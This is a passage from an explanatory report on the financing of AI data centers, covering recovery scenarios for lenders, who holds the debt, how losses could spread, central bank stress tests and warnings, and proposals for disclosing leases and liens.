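A guarantee from CoreWeave is worth less than one from Meta. CoreWeave owed $25.1 billion at the end of March, of which $11.7 billion was due by the end of 2027. In the third quarter, its net interest expense was $846 million, on revenue of $3.66 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). But CoreWeave has about $132.5 billion of revenue under contract, so it has a good chance of repaying its loans if its customers pay.

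### What the example project's lenders get back

In the $10 billion project, the tenant leaves in year four and the lenders decide to sell. The site and building fetch $3 billion, or 75% of what they cost. The chips fetch $1.5 billion, or 25%. After $0.3 billion in legal and selling costs, $4.2 billion is left for lenders who are owed $6.5 billion, so they recover 65%.

If a guarantor has backed part of the project's value and pays $1.5 billion, the lenders receive $5.7 billion, or 88%. In the next table, only the price of the chips changes, and the guarantor covers any shortfall up to $1.5 billion.

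| Chips sell for | Share of their original cost | Recovery without the guarantee | Recovery with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | 10% | 51% | 74% |
| $1.5 billion | 25% | 65% | 88% |
| $2.4 billion | 40% | 78% | 100% |
| $3.8 billion | 63% | 100% | 100% |

Without a guarantee, the chips would have to keep 63% of their value for lenders to be repaid in full. Faster repayment would help almost as much as the guarantee. If the vehicle had repaid $1 billion a year instead of $500 million, it would owe $5 billion, and the same $4.2 billion would cover 84% of the debt.

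The guarantee's value depends on whether the guarantor can pay. If the guarantor is a bankrupt tenant that pays its creditors 20 cents on the dollar, the $1.5 billion guarantee yields $0.3 billion, and recovery is 69%.

The lenders could also keep the data center and re-let it. Suppose it is empty for six months, then earns 20% less than before until the chips wear out at the end of year six, when the lenders sell the site for $3 billion. At an 8% discount rate, re-letting is worth about $4.6 billion today, or 70% of the debt, before legal costs. If the data center earns 40% less, re-letting is worth about $4.0 billion, or 62%. Re-letting therefore recovers more than a quick sale only if the vehicle's income falls by less than about a third. If November's 30–40% drop in multi-year chip rents lasts, it would be difficult to decide between the two.

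### Which lenders are best protected?

The ranking below assumes a slump in demand for AI computing, with most of the recovery figures taken from the examples above.

| Lender | Who or what repays it | Recovery in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bondholder | The whole company's earnings | Probably full repayment |
| Holder of guaranteed vehicle debt | Rent, then the property, then the guarantor | 88% |
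| Chip-backed lender | Customer contracts, then the chips | About 50% if chip prices halve |
| Unsecured creditor of a neocloud | Whatever secured lenders leave | 10–30% |
| Lender to a vehicle's owner | Whatever the vehicle's lenders leave | Nothing |

Holders of hyperscaler bonds are the best protected, even though the bonds have no collateral, because Alphabet, for example, would still earn advertising revenue if a data center failed. Pattekar (2026), in *Financing the AI Boom: Where Is the Credit Risk Ending Up?*, cites PIMCO's analysts, who wrote in May that four of the five hyperscalers had "barely positive" net leverage. Oracle's bondholders have less protection, and some of them might be better off with debt that Meta guarantees.

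A guarantee on a financing vehicle's debt could protect lenders less if the guarantor also sells chips. Nvidia has put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. One such deal, described by Chicago Booth, commits Nvidia to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through early 2032. That helps CoreWeave's lenders if a single customer leaves. In an industry-wide slump, Nvidia's promises would have the same weakness as Broadcom's guarantee, though Nvidia could probably afford to pay on many of them.

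S&P Global Ratings' *Research Update* (2025) gave CoreWeave debt a recovery rating of 5 in May 2025, which means an expected recovery of 10–30% for unsecured creditors. CoreWeave sold unsecured notes that month at 9.25% interest.

The parent's guarantees are one reason unsecured creditors recover so little. Suppose a neocloud fails with $2 billion of unpledged assets and $4 billion of unsecured notes, so noteholders would recover 50%. If it has also guaranteed a chip loan that ends up $2.3 billion short, the chip lenders claim that amount too, and each group recovers about 32% of its claim. The guarantee moves about $730 million from the noteholders to the chip lenders. In November CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). That should limit the number of unsecured creditors, but new secured loans would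 leave fewer unpledged assets for the existing ones.

A lender to the vehicle's owner is in the worst position. In the example project, it receives nothing from a sale unless the chips keep more than 63% of their value.

### How telecom lenders fared after 2001

The telecom bust is a useful comparison because lenders then also financed expensive networks ahead of demand. Global Crossing, which built undersea and overland fiber, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12.4 billion. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized company. At that price, all the shares were worth roughly $400 million, or about 3% of the old debt. Creditors also received some cash and new notes but still lost most of their money.

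WorldCom went bankrupt six months later, after a huge accounting fraud. Its bondholders received new notes and shares worth about 36 cents for each dollar owed, while holders of senior bonds issued by its subsidiary MCI received about 79 cents. MCI's bondholders had a more direct claim on a business with valuable assets.

AI lenders have some advantages over telecom lenders, since many have signed customer contracts to rely on and chip loans usually start repaying principal within a year or two. But fiber lasts for decades, so creditors who took shares in a bankrupt network could wait for internet traffic to catch up. Chicago Booth notes that the fiber of the late 1990s became indispensable, though much of the financing behind its first owners did not survive. A lender with a powered site could also wait, but chips that sat idle for five years would be worth very little.

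## Who holds the debt, and how far could losses spread?

When PIMCO or BlackRock buys bonds that pay for a data center, most of the money belongs to its clients, including pension funds, insurers and people saving for retirement. Few of them know which data center they have lent against. A loss shared by enough people may barely affect anyone's pension. The bigger danger is that worried investors sell other assets, or stop lending to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

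### Who owns the loans and bonds

There is no public list of who holds AI debt, so the best figures come from several partial counts. The ECB's May 2026 *Financial Stability Review* estimates how much private credit European institutions hold across all industries. IESE, a Spanish business school, covers American bonds. *AI disruption in private credit*, a BIS Bulletin (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026), examines business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend to small and mid-sized firms and must disclose their loans every quarter.

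| Holder | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in US investment-grade bonds | AI-related debt is about 15% of the market | How much each kind of investor holds |
| Direct lending funds | AI and IT loans are about 15% of portfolios | How much of this pays for data centers |
| BDCs | About $115 billion of loans to software firms | Similar detail for other private credit funds |
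| Euro area insurers | €211 billion of private credit, 2.3% of assets | AI's share |
| Euro area pension funds | €52 billion of private credit, 1.4% of assets | AI's share |
| Euro area banks | €62.5 billion of private credit, 0.2% of assets | AI's share, unused credit lines and all but 12 banks |

Many savers hold AI debt without having chosen it. A bond index fund usually buys more of a company's bonds when the company borrows more. A saver with $10,000 in a fund that matches the American investment-grade market has lent about $1,500 to AI-related borrowers. European savers are becoming more exposed too. The ECB warned on its blog in August that hyperscalers' euro bonds could tie investors more closely to American technology companies, whose shares many already own.

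Insurers and pension funds also made 70% of the commitments to global private credit funds between January 2017 and May 2026, according to the ECB. A private credit fund's loss is therefore often an insurer's or pension fund's loss too, and adding the two together would count it twice.

Some insurers buy AI debt directly. Athene, an insurer owned by Apollo, helped finance Anthropic's chips in a deal that Apollo helped arrange. The ECB reports that private equity firms have been buying American life insurers, and that the insurers they owned held over $700 billion of investments at the end of 2024. An insurer may find it harder to turn down a loan when its owner earns fees for arranging it.

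Private credit funds' share of AI lending is growing quickly. In June, the BIS found that direct lending funds had quadrupled their lending to AI and IT firms in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. More than one in three private credit deals in 2025 went to the AI industry, up from 17% in the previous five years. That figure comes from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial authorities, as reported in The Guardian's *Global finance watchdog warns over private credit industry fuelling AI boom* (2026). The portfolio and deal figures can both be right because portfolios still contain loans made before the boom.

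The ECB cites market estimates that private credit could provide up to 30% of the $3 trillion that data centers may need over the next few years. That would be at most $900 billion, almost two thirds the size of the American private credit market at the end of 2024. Today's modest exposures are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a crisis in 2029 might look like.

Banks lend to investors in private credit funds, to the funds themselves and to the companies the funds lend to, so one failed data center could hurt a bank in three ways. The ECB's €62.5 billion figure covers only money that funds have already drawn. In the United States, EconoTimes reported that the Federal Reserve had found nearly $1 trillion of AI exposure at banks. The risk depends on the borrowers, since a loan to Microsoft is much safer than one to a neocloud.

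### Loans to build AI and loans to firms it may replace

Warnings about "AI risk" in private credit often combine two kinds of loan. Loans for data centers and chips go bad if AI earns too little, while loans made years ago to software companies go bad if AI does their customers' work more cheaply.

Software loans are the better documented of the two. Avalos and colleagues find that software accounts for about a fifth of BDC lending and over 80% of BDCs' technology loans. Private credit loans to companies that sell software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion in 2025, or 19% of all direct loans, according to the BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026).

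That 19% is larger than the 15% that the BIS gives for AI and IT together, so the two figures must use different definitions or different sets of funds. The 15% is also a poor measure of data center lending. If software made up 80% of it, as it does at BDCs, only 3% of portfolios would be left for the rest of technology. Aldasoro and colleagues' figure of almost 8% for AI firms is higher, but their category is very broad. Some data center loans may also be counted as real estate instead.

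Even the published data contain mistakes. Advisor Perspectives' *Private Credit Should Worry About a Singularity in Software Debt* (2026) cites a Bloomberg News finding that one or more business development companies (BDCs) had classified at least 250 software loans, worth more than $9 billion, under other industries. Some of the borrowers were listed as retailers or food producers.

The risks of lending to software firms and to data centers partly offset each other, since an AI boom that hurts software firms should help data centers pay their debts. But both kinds of loan can also default at the same time.

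| What happens | Loans to data centers | Loans to software firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI sells well at high prices | Safe | At risk |
| AI disappoints its users | At risk | Mostly safe |
| AI works well but becomes very cheap | At risk | At risk |
| Interest rates rise sharply | At risk | At risk |

Cheap AI is a realistic possibility. In November, the ECB named competition from cheaper models as one threat to AI firms' valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Higher interest rates would hurt both borrowers with private loans, which usually have floating rates, and data center owners, who often need to refinance.

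Avalos and colleagues find that less than 1% of BDCs' software loans are behind on payments so far, a smaller share than for the BDCs' other loans. That is mildly reassuring, but some contracts let a borrower add interest to its debt instead of paying cash, which can hide trouble for a while.

A shock to software companies would affect many funds at once. About 60% of software lending by business development companies (BDCs) goes to firms that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from less than 10% in 2015. Losses would still be concentrated, because five BDCs hold around 37% of the loans, or roughly $43 billion.

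It is unclear how worried investors are. The BIS found in March that, since October 2025, BDCs with many software loans had performed about 5 percentage points worse than those with few. In July, Avalos and colleagues found almost no difference between the two groups' share prices relative to their dividends. Their data stopped at the end of 2025, so they may have missed a later fall. Their measure would also stay the same if a fund's price and dividend both fell by 5%.

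### How losses could travel

A fall in share prices makes existing debt riskier even if no borrower misses a payment. Suppose a neocloud is worth $10 billion and owes $6 billion, and its value typically moves by about 20% in a year. It would owe more than it was worth if its value fell by more than 40%. If yearly changes follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about 2%. If an AI scare then cuts its value to $7 billion, a further drop of about 14% would wipe out the remaining margin, and the chance of that is about 24%.

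This matters much less for Alphabet or Microsoft, which could lose half their market value and still be worth far more than they owe. But a fall in their share prices would affect many households. The BIS notes that American shares make up about 64% of a leading global index and that households now hold more of their wealth in shares, so a crash could reduce consumer spending more than in the past.

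Wider credit spreads could carry losses to companies outside AI. Suppose an investment-grade bond loses 7% of its price when its spread widens by one percentage point. If only AI borrowers' spreads widened by that much, a bond fund with 15% of its money in their bonds would lose about 1%. If investors became nervous about every company and all spreads widened by that much, the fund would lose 7%. Companies would also pay more to refinance, including those outside AI.

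The evidence so far shows little spillover to other bonds. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told two members of the European Parliament in November that heavy issuance had raised hyperscalers' own borrowing costs. ECB analysis found only small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields. But markets have so far faced only a large supply of new bonds, and a loss of confidence in the borrowers could have a much stronger effect.

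Losses can spread further when investors ask funds for their money back. ECB vice-president Vujčić warned that disappointment with AI could cause a wave of withdrawals and increase the risk of "forced asset sales", as quoted in World Socialist Web Site's *ECB says financial system recalls subprime bubble that sparked 2008 crisis* (2026). Private loans are hard to sell, so funds that allow withdrawals typically limit withdrawals to 5% of assets a quarter. A $10 billion fund that pays out the full 5% for four quarters in a row needs about $1.85 billion. If borrowers repay $1 billion that year, the fund has to find the other $850 million by selling loans, borrowing or using its cash.

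A fund in that position will be tempted to sell its best loans, because they fetch close to full price. That leaves the remaining investors with the worse loans, which gives everyone a reason to leave early. Avalos and colleagues cite research showing that cash and loan repayments usually cannot cover repeated withdrawals at the 5% limit. In early 2026, a large BDC paid out more than its cap for the first time. The BIS reports that some funds sold assets to make payouts their contracts didn't require, perhaps because refusing would have scared away future investors.

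Banks can make the squeeze worse by reducing credit lines. Suppose a fund has pledged a $4 billion chip loan to a bank that lends up to 75% of its value, and has borrowed the full $3 billion. If the chip loan is marked down by 10% to $3.6 billion, the bank will lend only $2.7 billion, and the fund has to repay $300 million, possibly in the same quarter that its investors are asking for their money back.

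The last channel is a cut in building by hyperscalers, which would reduce orders for their contractors and suppliers even without a fall in share prices or a panic. For example, a contractor might have $10 billion of revenue, $8 billion of materials and wages that vary with its work, and $1.5 billion of fixed costs. It would earn $500 million before interest and pay $250 million of interest. If its orders fell by 30%, it would lose $100 million before paying any interest.

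The hyperscalers' ability to cut spending protects their own bondholders but is the main risk for lenders to contractors. For example, Microsoft could protect its credit rating by canceling a few campuses, and some of the companies that expected to build them might then default.

### Would it be faster than a banking crisis?

Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, thinks a correction could be "much faster" than in past banking crises. He points to the links between institutions and the way their weaknesses interact (Wu, 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*). Much of the money comes through hedge funds and private credit vehicles, which have less oversight than banks, so supervisors might notice a problem only after it had spread.

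A hedge fund that has borrowed to buy bonds may have to find cash within a day if their price falls. Banks have more time because they have insured deposits and can borrow from the central bank in an emergency.

But investors cannot quickly withdraw much of the money behind AI debt. The ECB argues that insurers and pension funds are generally well placed to wait out a fall in prices, since they invest for decades and their customers cannot all demand payment immediately. Traditional private credit funds do not allow withdrawals before they wind up. Nor do listed BDCs, which hold about three quarters of the BDC software loans, so investors who want to leave must sell their shares to someone else. Even in a fund that does allow withdrawals, half the money would take more than three years to leave at 5% a quarter.

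Prices could therefore fall quickly while losses on loans took years to appear. The weakness in the ECB's argument is that AI borrowers need new money as well as investors willing to keep holding their existing debt. By the Fed's count, they issued more than $680 billion in the first ten months of 2026, or about $68 billion a month. If lenders kept every bond they owned but bought no new ones for three months, the borrowers would raise about $200 billion less. A hyperscaler could delay some buildings, but a neocloud with a loan falling due might fail.

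### What the tests found

The ECB's May review contains the most detailed published test. Its economists simulated a severe global shock to private credit in three stages and estimated the losses at euro area institutions.

| Stage | What the ECB assumed |
|---|---|
| 1. Private credit | 10% of loans default and lenders lose half of them; for software, 30% default and lenders lose 80% |
| 2. Other risky software debt | The software assumptions also apply to high-yield bonds and to loans that banks arrange for indebted companies |
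| 3. Market reaction | Shares fall 30% and high-yield bonds fall 25% |

With all three stages included, pension funds lost 5–6% of their assets and insurers about 4%, according to Asia Business Daily. Banks lost at most 1.3% of their equity, or about 0.1% of their assets. Banks lost less partly because private credit funds must repay bank loans before paying their own investors.

The market reaction caused by far the largest losses. If a fifth of insurers' €211 billion of private credit went to software firms, the defaults assumed in the first stage would cost them roughly €19 billion, or about 0.2% of their assets. That is only a twentieth of the total loss. A pension fund with 18% of its money in shares would lose 5.4% of its assets from the fall in share prices alone.

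But the ECB's test assumes the 30% fall in shares. It shows how much European institutions would lose, but not whether defaults in private credit could cause such a fall.

The ECB's test is also a better guide to losses from AI replacing software than to losses from an AI bust. Its harshest assumptions apply to software loans, and it holds the prices of investment-grade bonds constant. Hyperscalers sell mostly investment-grade bonds, so the test leaves out price falls in the market where much of the AI debt is. An insurer with 30% of its assets in these bonds would lose another 2.1% of its assets if their prices fell by 7%.

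The ECB returned to the subject in November with a short study, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026). *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the study puts the off-balance-sheet commitments of eight companies, including Anthropic, at more than $4 trillion. If earnings disappoint, these commitments would gradually become debt on the companies' balance sheets, and their credit ratings would suffer. *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (财联社, 2026) reports that the ECB also thinks the credit boom is very likely to cause overbuilding and credit losses even if AI transforms the economy.

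In its wider November review, the ECB judged that banks have no material direct exposure to a correction in AI assets but could still be hurt through their strong links with other lenders.

The Financial Stability Board's May report on private credit warned of "sizeable credit losses" if AI valuations fell sharply. The Guardian's account gives no estimate of their size but describes two causes. A shortage of electricity could delay or cancel data centers, or companies could build more of them than customers need. A lender could face both problems if a project opened two years late into a market that already had too much capacity.

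The Federal Reserve's November figures measure debts and commitments rather than losses in a crisis. 财联社 reports that almost all participants at the Fed's October policy meeting discussed the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint. Most noted that AI debt was growing rapidly, largely through complex and opaque structures.

According to Avalos and colleagues, the International Monetary Fund found in April that how well BDCs can handle withdrawals depends heavily on how severe the shock is. They also cite stress tests by the economists Chernenko and Scharfstein, in which a severe downturn could force private credit funds to sell a sizeable amount of assets. None of these exercises traces how a fall in AI revenue would affect the labs, then their landlords and lenders, and finally savers.

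### How similar is this to 2008?

The closest similarity is debt kept off the balance sheet of the company that may have to pay it. Lichtenberg recalls that in December 2007, Citigroup said it would move $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its balance sheet to prevent downgrades and fire sales. Meta's maximum exposure to Hyperion is almost as large, at about $46 billion.

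The consequences would probably be very different for Meta. At its first-quarter pace, it could cover its maximum exposure with less than five months of operating cash. Citigroup had large debts of its own and was already losing money on mortgages. Its vehicles also relied on short-term borrowing that lenders could refuse to renew within weeks, whereas Hyperion's debt is not due until 2049.

Credit ratings are another similarity. Before 2008, many mortgage bonds had top ratings that depended on house prices not falling nationwide. Ratings on AI debt often depend on a few companies. A downgrade of Meta would probably lower the ratings on both the Hyperion and El Paso debt, so an investor who owned both would be less diversified than it seemed. Investors have begun to ask for higher spreads on hyperscalers' bonds, but that may only be because there are many more of them for sale.

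The ECB also compares private credit with American subprime mortgages, the risky home loans behind the 2008 crisis.

| | Subprime mortgages, 2006 | US private credit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $1.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Share of US GDP | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| Borrowing by the investors | Often high | Low |
| Funding | Much of it short-term | Mostly long-term |

The ECB puts the leverage of American private credit funds at around 30%, which means their assets are roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times their equity. The loans they hold would have to lose roughly 70% of their value before the funds' own lenders lost anything. Euro area banks also have smaller exposures than they had to subprime, and more capital to absorb losses.

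Private credit is not the same as AI debt, however. The $1.1 trillion of public debt that the Fed ties to advanced computing is less than 4% of American GDP, well below subprime's share. Adding the $3 trillion of commitments would bring the total to about 14%, above subprime's share. The comparison therefore depends on whether the commitments are counted, though counting them exaggerates the danger because most of them pay for something useful.

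The best reason to expect a milder outcome is the tenants' financial strength. Subprime borrowers who could not refinance their homes often had no other way to pay, whereas Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could pay their rents from older businesses. OpenAI and most neoclouds could not, and Oracle is a less certain case, so these are the companies whose failure would test the private lenders.

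A repeat of the bank failures of 2008 therefore looks unlikely. A freeze in lending to smaller companies is more plausible, and the BIS warns that these companies provide a large share of new jobs. A packaging manufacturer, for example, might be unable to renew a sound loan because its lender ran short of cash when investors read about empty data centers and asked for their money back.

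## What should be disclosed, and what are authorities doing?

Lenders might be less likely to abandon sound companies in an AI slump if they knew who had money in data centers. But bondholders, chip lenders and bank supervisors each lack different facts, and some of those facts would be useful even if only a supervisor saw them.

### What outsiders cannot see

| What is hidden | What would reveal it | Who most needs it |
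|---|---|---|
| When a tenant may leave, and the most a guarantor would then pay | Exit dates, guarantee caps and conditions for each large lease | Investors in the tenant or the vehicle |
| Which debts have a claim on a building or a batch of chips | A list of liens by site or serial number, with the size and rank of each debt | Lenders |
| Which loans depend on the same customer | The main customers behind each loan | Lenders, funds' investors and supervisors |
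| How much the funds that lend have borrowed | Each fund's debt and the loans it has pledged | Funds' investors and supervisors |
| What banks have promised to vehicles and funds | Drawn and undrawn credit lines, by borrower | Bank supervisors |

Listed American companies must already disclose their guarantees and future leases, as Meta does for Hyperion. But privately owned developers and financing vehicles generally do not have to publish accounts, and even Meta's note on Hyperion has gaps.

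A lease can be worth far less if the tenant can leave early. Suppose two tenants each sign a 20-year lease at $500 million a year, so both landlords can advertise $10 billion of rent. One tenant cannot leave early, but the other can leave after four years and has given a guarantee capped at $1 billion. The second landlord can count on four years' rent plus the guarantee, which is $3 billion at most.

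Shared customers are harder to spot because no single contract shows them. Suppose a fund has lent $200 million to each of ten neoclouds, and seven of them rent most of their chips to the same lab. If the lab's failure causes all seven to default and the fund recovers 65% of those loans, it loses $490 million, about a quarter of what it lent. An investor who saw only ten separate borrowers might have expected one failure to cost the fund $70 million.

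Undrawn credit lines also make exposures look smaller than they are. A bank that has promised a vehicle $3 billion and paid out $1 billion may have to lend the rest just as the project runs into trouble.

A borrower's own statement would help least against assets being pledged more than once. Tricolor, for example, allegedly gave its bond buyers false assurances. A list of liens would be much harder to falsify if lenders supplied the entries and someone compared them.

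### What the BIS recommends

The BIS warned about exit clauses and assets pledged more than once, but its June chapter does not propose disclosing leases or liens. Most of its advice on financial rules concerns banks and nonbank lenders, such as funds and insurers.

| BIS advice | Does it bear on AI project debt? |
|---|---|
| Detailed reporting of non-banks' leverage, their links with banks and private credit exposures | Yes, if the reports identify data center loans |
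| Stricter liquidity rules for open-ended funds | Partly, where such funds hold AI loans |
| Minimum haircuts on loans against securities | Only where investors borrow against AI bonds or shares |
| More central clearing of trades | Very little |
| Full and consistent application of the Basel III bank rules | Indirectly, by helping banks survive losses of any kind |

The most relevant item is reporting, where the BIS wants regulators to keep working on detailed reports about private credit and the links between banks and other lenders. It calls the data gaps a vulnerability in themselves, because "authorities cannot respond to risks they cannot see". These reports could fill the last two gaps in the list above, and perhaps the one on shared customers.

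If the forms had a single category for technology, though, they would combine loans to data centers with loans to software firms that AI may replace. Even a well-designed form can produce inaccurate data if funds misclassify their loans, as some did by filing software loans under retail and food.

A haircut is the difference between what collateral is worth and what a lender will lend against it. If a hedge fund can borrow $98 million against $100 million of bonds, the haircut is 2% and the fund's leverage is 50 times. A minimum haircut of 10% would limit its leverage to 10 times. A small fall in price would then be less likely to force the fund to sell its hyperscaler bonds.

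The BIS proposal covers only securities financing, in which investors borrow against bonds or shares. The example project's $8 billion loan against $10 billion of buildings and chips effectively has a 20% haircut, but the BIS's minimum haircut would not apply to it.

Authorities could tighten liquidity rules for open-ended funds, which let investors withdraw money while the fund continues, by making them hold more cash. A fund with 10% of its assets in cash could meet two quarters of withdrawals at the usual 5% cap without selling a loan, though it would earn less in normal times. The cash would give the fund more time before it had to sell a data center loan, but it wouldn't improve the loan's quality.

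### What authorities have done since June

Much of the public response has been warnings and better estimates. In July, the Bank of England found that weaknesses in credit markets, including private credit, had persisted and in some cases grown since December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). In October, the International Monetary Fund warned that complex AI financing could threaten financial stability if returns disappointed, according to Usim's *$1.4trn AI financing exposure threatening global markets* (2026).

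By 26 November, the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It singled out vehicles that rely on hyperscalers' leases, purchase agreements and guarantees. According to Morningstar, the Bank believes these arrangements make it harder to judge whether hyperscalers could meet their future liabilities. The Bank also expects AI companies to need more financing in 2027.

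The estimates have improved a lot since June, because the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have both published totals that include leases and guarantees. Supervisors can use these totals to judge the size of the problem, but a lender still can't find out from them whether someone else has a claim on a particular rack of chips.

The Bank of England has also been trying to find out more about private markets. In December 2025 it was planning a stress test of private credit firms, according to Newswav's *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot com bubble*. Andrew Bailey promised in the Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* that private markets would remain "a key focus". A stress test could fill some of the gaps if the Bank asks different lenders about the same borrowers and matches their answers. If it only adds up each firm's estimated losses, it may miss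 borrowers that several lenders share.

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB). At the end of August, he warned of a possible disorderly market correction in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). The FSB cannot pass laws, so its members would have to act on any recommendations themselves. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports that Canada's bank supervisor and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, have also raised concerns about AI. The three bodies' concerns included high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks, so their warnings are only partly about data center debt.

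The ECB traced the opacity to companies that own stakes in one another and promise to buy from or finance one another. In the same November review, it argued that rules for non-banks should take more account of risks to the whole financial system. Its stated aim, which extends beyond AI, was to keep markets working under stress.

In the United States, the Fed added its section on data center leverage in November. The SEC's August lawsuit over Tricolor enforces existing law and has no direct connection to AI.

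American regulators already receive some of the missing data. Insurers list the bonds they own in annual statements to state regulators, and many managers of private funds confidentially report their funds' borrowing to the SEC. These records are hard to combine because one may list Hyperion's debt under Beignet, while another shows only a loan to a fund that owns some of that debt.

Rating agencies can see private contracts that other outsiders cannot, so their ratings give investors some of the benefit of knowing the hidden terms. S&P rated the Hyperion debt, and KBRA has published what it looks for in AI computing deals. But investors cannot check how much weight an agency gave to an exit clause, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

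### Why the Bank of England proposed lower bank capital

The Bank of England proposed lower capital requirements for major UK banks on the same day it warned about AI debt. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer loans at less than their full value.

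The changes would lower the requirement for Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses best, by about half a percentage point, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). That would bring the requirement to the Bank of England's benchmark of around 13%, which the Bank lowered from 14% in December 2025.

The BIS had urged governments to resist "broad-based deregulation under the umbrella of simplification". It argued that giving up banks' stronger capital for short-term competitive reasons would remove a buffer that the whole financial system relies on.

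The Bank of England thinks its changes make bank capital rules more proportionate and better targeted, and free banks to lend more to British households and companies. It normally sets an extra 2% buffer that it can release in a downturn, and it wants to offset this buffer with lower minimum requirements for domestic lending. "Reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability," its Financial Policy Committee wrote, as quoted in Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

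According to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026), the reduction frees at least £8 billion of capital and could support £175 billion of new lending. The lending estimate assumes that banks use all the freed capital for loans rather than dividends or share buybacks. It also seems to assume mostly safe loans, because at a 13% requirement, £8 billion supports only about £62 billion of loans that count at full value, as many company loans do. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) attributes the £175 billion to the Bank's wider reforms, which may explain part of the difference.

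The UK proposal to lower bank capital requirements goes in the direction the BIS warned against, but it is a small step and has little to do with AI. The lower minimum applies to domestic lending, so a loan to a data center in Texas should not qualify. The cut removes just under 4% of the capital UK banks must hold, and euro area banks' losses in the ECB's private credit test were small. The bigger concern is that other countries might use the UK's decision to justify larger cuts.

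### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Companies have good reasons to keep some terms secret. A rival could learn from a lease how much Meta pays for power or where it plans to expand, and a landlord could use one tenant's rent to bargain with the next. But investors mainly need exit dates, guarantee caps and the size of the debt, which reveal much less. Meta published the main terms of its Hyperion lease and guarantee and still went on to announce a similar deal in El Paso. CoreWeave keeps finding lenders even though it discloses the interest rates on its chip loans.

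Lenders can also check for double pledging without showing one another their contracts. A shared register could store a coded version of each serial number and alert two lenders if their codes matched. Banks in Singapore began building a registry to catch duplicate trade loans in 2020, after several commodity traders allegedly borrowed more than once against the same goods.

US lien registers already record claims on pledged assets, but lenders cannot search them by chip or see how much the borrower owes. Since 2006, aircraft lenders have been able to search an international registry by serial number. A similar registry for chips would need far more entries (xAI's Colossus cluster alone has 200,000 chips), so it might have to record racks or batches instead. It would also not cover loans secured on shares in a special-purpose vehicle rather than on the chips themselves.

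Reporting would cost small borrowers more in proportion to their debt. If it cost $2 million a year, it would add 0.025 percentage points to the annual cost of an $8 billion loan but five points to that of a $40 million loan. Small borrowers therefore need an exemption. It should depend on a company's total debt rather than the size of each loan, because double pledging is most plausible at a neocloud with fifty small loans from different funds. Large borrowers should already have most of the information because their lenders ask for it. Reconstructing it after a failure can cost more than reporting it, and in the First Brands case $7 million was not enough for the examiner.

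More evidence supports the objection that new rules would push deals somewhere less visible. In 2014, the SEC required detailed loan data for publicly registered mortgage bonds. As of September 2025, no private company had sold such a bond since 2013, though unregistered sales to large institutions continued. The rule cannot be the whole reason, because registered sales had almost stopped before the SEC adopted it. But AI borrowers already raise a lot of money through private deals and could easily raise more.

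The BIS proposes treating similar risks alike wherever they arise. For AI debt, that could mean making the tenant responsible for disclosure. A listed hyperscaler would have to disclose when it can leave its leases and what guarantees it has given, whether its landlord borrowed from a bank, an insurer or a fund in the Cayman Islands. This would not work for a deal between a private lab and a private lender. An advantage of lien registers is that lenders want to use them to protect their priority for repayment.

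Large lenders can demand the terms they need, and the buyers of Anthropic's chip debt charged much more where Broadcom gave no guarantee. According to Radar Digital, the Bank of England found that some private credit funds have become more selective about AI and want to reduce or redistribute their exposure. That is evidence of caution, but a fund that redistributes a loan may pass it to someone who knows less about it.

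A lender can insist on seeing its own contract but not anyone else's. It may also have to give up some checks to win a deal. Avalos and colleagues find that credit spreads have narrowed recently on loans by business development companies (BDCs), the American funds that must publish their holdings. Narrower spreads reduce the cushion against losses. A saver whose pension fund holds the debt cannot make any such demands.

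Investors may not use the information even if it is published, as Avalos and colleagues found with BDCs' software loans. But Bloomberg used the BDCs' reports to find the misfiled loans, and journalists could not have checked a private fund that publishes no list of its loans in the same way.
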